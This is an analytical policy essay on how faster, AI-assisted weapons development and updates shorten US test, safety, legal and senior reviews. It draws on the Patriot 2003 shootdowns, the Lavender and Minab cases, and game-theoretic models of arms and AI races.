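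Reviewing each version less thoroughly has no upfront drawback, and nobody has to announce the change. The records still list 12 versions received and 12 reviewed, but missed flaws rise from 0.033 to 0.52 a month.

Waivers can catch more flaws than equal shares of review time if someone chooses them well. Suppose the reviewer can tell in advance which four of the 12 versions contain 90 per cent of the flaws. If those four get five days each and the other eight go through unread, the reviewer misses about 0.21 flaws a month, less than half as many as with equal shares. If the choice is no better than chance, the number rises to 0.83. Somebody has to decide which changes are minor before anyone has examined them closely, and that person is usually under the same pressure to save time. The "material change" test in the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum relies on this kind of judgement.

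Automated review is the only one of the four whose capacity can grow with the technology that causes the backlog. A test program can run on every version overnight. If a tool finds half of all serious flaws before the human review starts, missed flaws fall from 0.52 to 0.26 a month. To get back to 0.033, the tool would have to find about 94 per cent. That would be difficult, because a test usually covers only failures that somebody thought of, and somebody also has to check that the tool works. People may also take less care once they have the tool. If the reviewer trusts it and spends only half a day on each version, missed flaws rise back to 0.47 a month, which removes most of the benefit.

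### Automation bias

Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias. It leads people to miss problems that the machine does not flag, and to follow its advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both mistakes in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid were worse at monitoring the instruments than those who had none. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A laboratory task cannot show how often trained weapons reviewers would do the same.

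Reviewers often have good reason to rely on an automated test program. If it has been right about the last 500 updates, repeating its checks by hand will almost always turn up nothing new. Because its errors are so rare, reviewers also get little practice at catching them. A heavier workload makes them rely on the program even more, since they need the time it saves for other work.

The US armed forces acknowledge the danger in their own targeting guidance, which they revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In the same document, the armed forces expect AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would leave people less time for that oversight. They also foresee AI initiating actions while people monitor, which would move those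 people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Updates that are safe only on their own

Even a reviewer who examines every update carefully can miss a danger that comes from combining two of them. For example, one update to a strike drone might teach its recognition software to accept partly hidden vehicles. This produces more false matches, but the reviewer approves it because an operator confirms every match. A second update lets the drone complete an attack after losing its radio link. Another reviewer approves it because the recognition software in service at the time rarely makes a false match. A drone with both updates might lose its link, mistake a tractor under a tarpaulin for a target, and attack it with no operator able to stop it.

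The number of combinations grows faster than the number of updates. Four updates form six pairs, and 12 form 66. If units can install each update separately, 12 updates allow 4,096 different versions of the drone. An army can avoid most of these versions by making every unit install the updates in order, and it can test the complete software instead of only the latest change. But the test would expose the fault in this example only if somebody thought to combine a half-hidden civilian vehicle with a lost link.

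### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's software tracks objects by radar and classifies them. On 23 March it classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, and both airmen died. On 2 April the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot unit fired on it, killing the pilot.

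A British board of inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic, and instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It is rare to have such direct evidence of what would have happened if the people in charge had taken more time.

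The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings on Patriot in 2005. It considered the system a success against ballistic missiles. Patriot units had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. But the system's largely automatic operation, and the crews' training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the crews were monitoring about 41,000 allied flights, more than 4,000 for each of those nine missiles. With that many flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

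The Patriot case bears on development because important parts of the problem existed before the war. Designers had chosen the classification criteria and the automatic mode of operation. The Defense Science Board also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already shown this. The Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so faster development was not to blame. People with authority had years to act on the exercise results, but extra time for review only helps if somebody acts on the findings.

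### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man.

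The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess each strike to limit harm to civilians. In both accounts a person approves the targets, but the accounts differ on how much that person checked.

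If the officer's figure were typical, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours of work. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. The real workload would have been smaller, since the military would not attack everyone on the list. Longer checks were therefore possible, but they would have required more staff or a slower campaign.

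More time would not have helped much with the check as the officer described it. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman the system marked by mistake, for example because she was using a militant's phone, but it cannot catch a wrongly marked male civilian. The formula in the workload example assumes that reviewers spend their time looking for the flaws that matter.

+972 also described how the army approved the system itself, in a step that resembled a weapons test. The army reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved the use of its lists. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. A 10 per cent error rate might be acceptable in a tool that suggests names for analysts to investigate, but it is far more dangerous if the investigation lasts 20 seconds. Whoever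 approves such software needs to know how carefully people will check its output, and that can change as the workload grows.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by about 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances, but American targeting data still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

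The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its report by mid-October 2026. Its leaders intended to withhold it at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation.

By their account, the false listing predated any use of AI in the process. Staff entered the site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, which is made by the American company Palantir and combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The school then became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work on target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, took minutes with Maven. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, relied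 too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The officials' account supports the claim that staff relied too much on AI, but it does not show that an AI system mistook the school for a military building or ordered the strike. If the account is right, the staff made the first of the two mistakes that automation bias produces by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was valid. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

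Speed was only one of the causes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said that the order for such a large attack left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also reduced its capacity to check them. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts about the school.

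A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to verify the target adequately and had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead stressed the outdated classification, though both explanations could be true. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which suggests the error was in choosing the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make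 its case for war crimes convincing.

The Minab strike is weak evidence about weapons development, because the Tomahawk is a decades-old missile and no known update to it played a part. The strike is more relevant to the introduction of Maven, which the Pentagon made central to its operations within about a year. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. A review before fielding could check for this by asking users what they expect the software to catch, then giving them targets with outdated information.

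Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors people may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions have already caught some anomalies. In February, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven already ran checks much like these. Now that it does, they have better grounds for trusting it and more reason to skip their own checks.

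## What reviews must an American weapon pass, and how are they being shortened?

The United States publishes many of its rules for checking weapons, so outsiders can see which checks the Pentagon is shortening. A new American weapon normally goes through testing, a safety review and a legal review, and it needs permission to connect to military networks. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons. Since 2025 the Pentagon has halved the office that oversees operational tests, ordered the creation of a board that can waive internal Pentagon rules, and set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons.

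### Testing

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions meant to resemble combat. A drone might recognise nearly every tank on a test range and still fail the operational test because soldiers cannot work its controls in the dark.

In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so that the services buying a weapon would not be its only judges. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full-rate production until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on the results.

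The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest published version of the directive, adds requirements for weapons with autonomous functions. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also confirm that programmers can quickly adapt its software to new data.

After the first operational tests, every change needs enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. If a change affects the weapon's operating states, such as searching, tracking or attacking, or the rules for moving between them, the directive may also require a new operational test of the whole system. The operational test office decides whether to order one. One of the two invented drone updates described earlier is a change of this kind, because it adds a route from "link lost" to "attack" by letting the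 drone complete an attack after losing its radio link. A new test could reveal that this update is dangerous in combination with the other one, which makes the drone more likely to mistake a tractor for a target.

### Safety, law and networks

Engineers follow military standard 882E for the safety review. They list what could go wrong, such as a warhead exploding too early, and rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. They also rate the software by how much control it has, and software that can act before anyone could step in gets the most demanding checks. Some risk always remains, and the greater it is, the more senior the official who must accept it.

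In the weapons legal review, military lawyers ask whether any specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether its intended use would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that troops cannot direct it at a military target. The lawyers can answer these questions about a rifle largely from its design, but for targeting software they also need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what terrain, which they can learn only from the testers. Cuts to testing therefore weaken the legal review even if the lawyers have as much time as before.

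Permission to connect to networks is called an authority to operate. An official grants it after judging whether an intruder could use the system to get into the network or take control of the weapon. This judgment matters more for weapons that receive updates by radio, because an attacker could use the same connection.

### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 to reduce the chance of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", a phrase quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. Under the current version, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The undersecretary for research and engineering must also approve it before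 development, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

These officials verify, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot do so, it will stop or request an operator's input. They must also be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

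Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
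- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

How the operator describes the target can decide whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. In Just Security's example of a brigade's drone swarm and the scattered tanks, the drones could arguably avoid senior review because a person chose the formation. They would need that review if the brigade intended to send them to find any tank of that model in the valley.

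The exemption for defensive weapons exists because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But Patriot would probably have qualified while protecting a base in 2003, the year it shot down two friendly aircraft. The directive also covers only weapons, so it appears to exclude Maven, the software that helped produce the target list for the first day of the Iran war. Maven recommends targets, and other systems strike them.

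In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review would still apply.

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, which the Pentagon introduced in 2012. Piloted drones and missile defences made up much of what the Pentagon was then buying, and both were exempt, so the absence of reviews does not mean that anyone evaded the rule. Some weapons may have been required to undergo the review since then, but the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The 2023 directive calls for officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, so the Pentagon should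 have the records to show whether any have.

### When an update needs a new review

Each check has its own test for whether a changed weapon must go through it again.

| Check | Change that calls for a new check |
|---|---|
| Testing after the first operational tests | Any change, at least to confirm that critical safety features still work |
| Safety review of a counter-drone weapon | A material change that creates a new risk |
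| Legal review under US Army policy | A substantial change to the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that takes the weapon outside its earlier approval |

Under these rules, an update can need senior approval without needing a new legal opinion. This may be true of the update that teaches a drone to recognise tanks covered with tyres, because it changes the algorithm in response to a new countermeasure, and the directive lists both as changes that can require senior approval. If the drone is autonomous and not exempt, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials might have to approve the update before development and again before fielding, while the unit at the front wants it within hours.

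Officials could avoid this by defining the original approval broadly, for example to cover any attempt to disguise a tank. Later updates would then need no senior review, but officials would be approving them before anyone had measured their performance.

### Fewer testers and a board that can waive rules

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law. The armed services run most trials themselves, but the office's staff independently check the services' test plans and results and decide when a changed autonomous weapon needs another full test.

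The cut may have done little harm if the office was duplicating work. But if the staff now spend half as long on each weapon, they may miss many more serious flaws. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer who has two and a half days for each version instead of five misses about 3.5 times as many.

Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 went further. It requires Department of War officials to remove "blockers" from policies that include "test and evaluation and certification" and authorities to operate. Officials are to judge trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war, because Hegseth expects the faster side to win. He also directs the undersecretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

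The board's power to waive requirements could be broad. It cannot waive operational testing of major programmes, because a statute requires it, but cheap drones may cost too little to count as major programmes. Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, and so is much of the American system of legal reviews, because the United States has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36. The memorandum's wording might allow the board to claim authority over both. However, the directive reserves waivers of the senior review for the deputy secretary, and the memorandum does not settle which rule prevails. Waiving a legal review would also not make an unlawful weapon lawful, and troops might be the first to discover that it is unlawful.

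The undersecretary who sets up the board also has duties under the directive that can conflict with that role: overseeing the standards for developmental testing and serving as one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. An undersecretary who takes both jobs seriously could use the board to remove pointless paperwork and protect useful tests. But the memorandum ranks projects by speed and impact and requires officials to report on them every month, with no similar requirement to report faults that testers found in time.

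Testing of autonomous weapons may also move closer to the people who want to field them. Greenberg Traurig's analysis of the Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command recommends watching the new portfolio office for unmanned systems for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing. The task force would also handle training and deployment. Operators and engineers who work together can fix problems quickly, as they do in Ukraine. But a commander who has to deploy a weapon by a certain date has an incentive to call it ready, and Congress created the independent test office to deal with that conflict of interest.

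Over the same period, the Pentagon has added at least one check, requiring human approval of certain AI-generated code under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers must review AI-written tests about as rigorously as code written by hand, and must record which models and important datasets they used to write or test the software. If one model writes both a program and its test, both could contain the same misunderstanding, and the software would pass. An investigator could later use the record to find out that the same model wrote both.

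### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop. Counted from the signing, the deadline was 3 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says officials must also review key guidance every year to keep up with advances in AI. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

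Press coverage up to early December 2026 does not indicate that the Pentagon has published a revised directive. It may have issued one quietly, as the armed forces did with their targeting guidance in April, or it may have missed the deadline. The exemptions and signatures described above therefore come from the 2023 text, and the Pentagon may already have changed them.

The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version of the directive with the current one, and AI changed a great deal in that time. Annual review could close gaps soon after they appear, such as the unclear status of a swarm whose targets have scattered. But weapons programmes often last longer than a year, so a company might win approval to start development under one set of rules and seek approval to field the weapon under another. If companies expect the rules to loosen, they have a reason to wait.

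### Ten days for a legal review

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons shows how the Pentagon is shortening reviews. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information, and the services must share completed reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not get an extensive legal review. For systems that have passed their tests, officials are to cut the wait for an authority to operate from months to days or weeks.

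The ten-day target does not include the time engineers spend collecting evidence, so lawyers can still insist on proper test data by declaring a file incomplete. If McKee and Colclough are right that most of the delay occurs while requests for legal review pass through headquarters, the target could remove most of the wait without requiring lawyers to review files faster.

Other parts of the memorandum make it harder to reject a request. An official who does so must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. If the official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant must notify the defense secretary's office. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrected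 version also routes legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The reviews are finished by then, but the adviser works for an organisation whose purpose is to get counter-drone weapons into use.

Hegseth defends the changes by arguing that slow approval can also get people killed. A drone attack killed three American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan in January 2024, although that does not show that a slow review left them unprotected. Unauthorised drones have also been flying over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Kommersant's *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*, a Russian newspaper report on the memorandum, relays his complaint that approvals get stuck in slow, uncoordinated procedures carried out one after another, which puts troops at risk. If that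 description is accurate, offices could save time by working in parallel, without reducing scrutiny.

Counting delay as a risk is reasonable if officials also count what more review would find. In the earlier example, one version in ten has a serious flaw, and each day of review uncovers about 39 per cent of the flaws still hidden. Suppose every missed flaw causes an accident as bad as a drone attack. If each day without the weapon carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that it would have stopped, reviewers should stop after eight days, because the ninth day has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw. If the daily chance of an attack is only 1 in 10,000, they should continue for 12 days. These numbers are invented, but they show that a short limit can be right for a base under threat, and that a much lower threat may justify only a few more days.

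The risk of delay is hard to compare fairly with the risk of too short a review. A base's 30-day wait is visible, but when a review ends after ten days, nobody knows what another day would have found. An official who blocks a weapon must explain the decision in writing, but the published accounts describe no similar duty to explain an approval to the task force.

Approving officials must also issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Troops can then use a system while staff finish the longer-term paperwork. This works well if only paperwork remains. But if staff still have to find out how a jammer affects civilian aircraft, troops may depend on the jammer by the time they do, and taking it away will be harder than not approving it in the first place.

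Officials must also reuse earlier work. A service may skip a new safety review only if an earlier one covered the same system, configuration and use. The general principle is looser. If another service or agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use the existing documents to speed up approval for a commander who faces the same threat. But two bases can face the same threat in very different surroundings. A gun that safely shot down drones over an empty desert range might be dangerous beside a town, where its bullets would land among houses.

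According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, leaves the rules on when troops may use them unchanged, and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of troops or the public. It also warns officials not to count a purchase or delivery as a success until operators have what they need to use the system lawfully and safely, including training. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A reviewer could use it to learn within minutes about a fault that took another service weeks to find.

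Many of the weapons covered by the memorandum probably do not need the senior review, because they either defend bases against drones under an operator's supervision or only jam drones. For those weapons, the main protection against a bad design is the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which the memorandum shortens.

### Legal reviews in other countries

Article 36 leaves the method of review to each government. Sweden and the United States both began reviewing weapons in 1974, before the protocol existed. In Sweden, a delegation of legal, military, medical and technical experts conducts the reviews, while in Britain military lawyers at a defence ministry research centre do so. A mixed group can question test data more expertly than lawyers alone, but it is harder to assemble every time a developer releases an update.

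More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the usual estimate is that only about 20 have a formal review procedure. The number could be higher, because no state has to publish its reviews or even say that it conducts them. Russia and China are parties and publish little about their reviews, so American officials cannot easily tell how long a rival's legal reviews take or whether they happen at all.

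States that buy weapons abroad have the same duty to review them as states that develop their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advises buyers not to rely solely on the seller's review. A buyer can manage this for a missile that doesn't change after delivery. But a small country that buys drones with wireless updates would need lawyers and engineers who can judge each new version, and it may not have access to the code.

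## Why do rivals keep accelerating when both fear the result?

A state that fields new weapons too slowly may fail to deter a war or may lose one. Delay can also kill people in wars that nobody loses, for example by keeping soldiers in frontline positions that drones could hold. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS describes this use of drones in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

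Slow adaptation is also expensive. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* reports that defense officials describe a "math problem" in the Middle East, where American and allied forces fire far more expensive interceptors at waves of cheap Iranian drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that American operations in 2026 showed that the military was slow to buy new technology and applied battlefield lessons to training slowly and incompletely. The committee also complains of thin munitions stocks and limited factory capacity, which shorter reviews would not fix.

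In his January 2026 Department of War memorandum, Hegseth offers no evidence for his claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which the law and security website Lawfare takes to mean alignment between humans and AI. He does not estimate either risk, name a battle lost through slow adoption, or discuss an accident. He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". But a race between weapons programmes rewards speed only if the weapons work. Hegseth also claims that the United States already leads, and that no other military can replicate its two decades of combat data. If so, the United States could give up part of its lead to make time for testing.

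Ukraine has a much stronger case for developing weapons quickly than a country at peace does. A country at peace has more time to find out whether a weapon is safe, but it cannot be sure how long the peace will last.

### The security dilemma

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up racing, because much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such purely defensive options. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid a neighbour's coast or cut off its colonies. Similarly, a state with a factory that can build a million drones a year may want them only for defence, but its neighbours have to plan for what the drones could do.

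Officials can make the dilemma worse by leaving out the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, but left out the possibility that neither would. Hegseth's memorandum similarly weighs American speed against American caution but omits what would happen if both sides took longer.

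A government may also assume that its peaceful intentions are obvious to its rival. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Anyone who believes this will treat a rival's objections or new weapons as proof of hostile plans. But a government that understands the dilemma may make the opposite mistake and try to reassure an aggressor. Jervis thinks British leaders did this in the 1930s when they took Hitler for a man with limited grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started.

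### When reassurance works

Whether reassurance can help depends on what each state would do if it trusted the other. Suppose states A and B can each wait for a full review of a new weapon or rush it into service. Each cell below shows invented payoffs, first A's and then B's, with higher numbers being better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by rushing while the other waits:

| | B waits | B rushes |
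|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. Rushing gains A one point in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. In this game, each state does best when both wait:

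| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should do whatever it expects B to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from waiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above one half. Reassurance works by raising *p*. If B can convince A that B will probably wait, A has no reason to rush.

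In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that B waits, waiting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Rushing is worth one point more at every value of *p*. Even if B made A certain that it would wait, A would rush and get 4 points instead of 3. To change A's choice, someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever rushes.

Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the stag hunt table, a state that waits while its rival rushes gets 1. If that outcome were less harmful and the state got 1.5, it should wait once *p* exceeds one third. American officials disagreed about how harmful falling behind would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought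 catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first.

Repetition can also encourage restraint. If two states expect to play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, each may hold back today so that the other holds back tomorrow. Weapons updates do recur, but each state would need to see whether the other had waited for human review, and states reveal little about their reviews.

The memorandum's stated aims are "dominance" and "overmatch", which suggest a government that would want to get ahead even if its rival stood still, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a government can want a lead in research and production without wanting to skip tests, since an unreliable weapon may help nobody. The decision about how much to test could therefore be a stag hunt even if the wider competition is not.

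### Racing to the precipice

The payoff tables allow only two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who can give up safety little by little. The model concerns teams racing to build the first true AI, though the paper suggests that it can also describe other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a rival's success is as good for a team as its own, and at *e* = 1, it is as bad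 as a disaster.

The value of µ determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to a team's score, which is a huge advantage if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's. They have no reason to behave differently, so suppose both choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. One of them now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

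- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ.
- In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its project is now less likely to succeed by ε, so the team loses ε/2.

The team keeps cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and it stops when *se*/µ = 1/2. Both teams therefore settle at

*s* = µ/(2*e*),

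and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(2*e*). If µ is at least 2*e*, cutting corners never pays and both teams choose complete safety.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Yet each is making its best choice given what the other is doing.

For *n* teams, the safety level becomes µ/(*ne*). A team with more competitors is less likely to win, so it loses less by taking risks, but it gains as much as before by pulling ahead. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, five teams settle at a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. For two teams with the same µ, reducing the enmity *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50 per cent to zero.

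The effect of knowledge is less obvious. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

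In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety heavily, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by ∆, the second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than ∆. The leader can deter it from trying by setting its own safety at ∆/*e*, so a leader with a small lead must take large risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and *e*, as the last two rows show.

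More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

If the model applies to weapons at all, automation may lower µ. Rivals who use similar design software differ less in capability, and faster design leaves review as the main place to save time. Both sides would then be more tempted to skimp on review, even if they became no more hostile.

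### Where the model fits weapons badly

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends and that the winner's lead is then permanent. The contest between Russian antennas and Ukrainian jammers has no such end, so coming first on any one occasion brings a smaller reward than in the model. But the temptation to skimp on safety returns with every new version.

In the model, only the winner's safety matters, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. In a weapons competition, both sides deploy the weapons they build, so faults in either side's weapons can do harm. The harm also falls unevenly. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, it kills the driver, while the government that skipped the test may lose very little. A government that bears so little of the harm has more reason to cut safety than a team in the model does.

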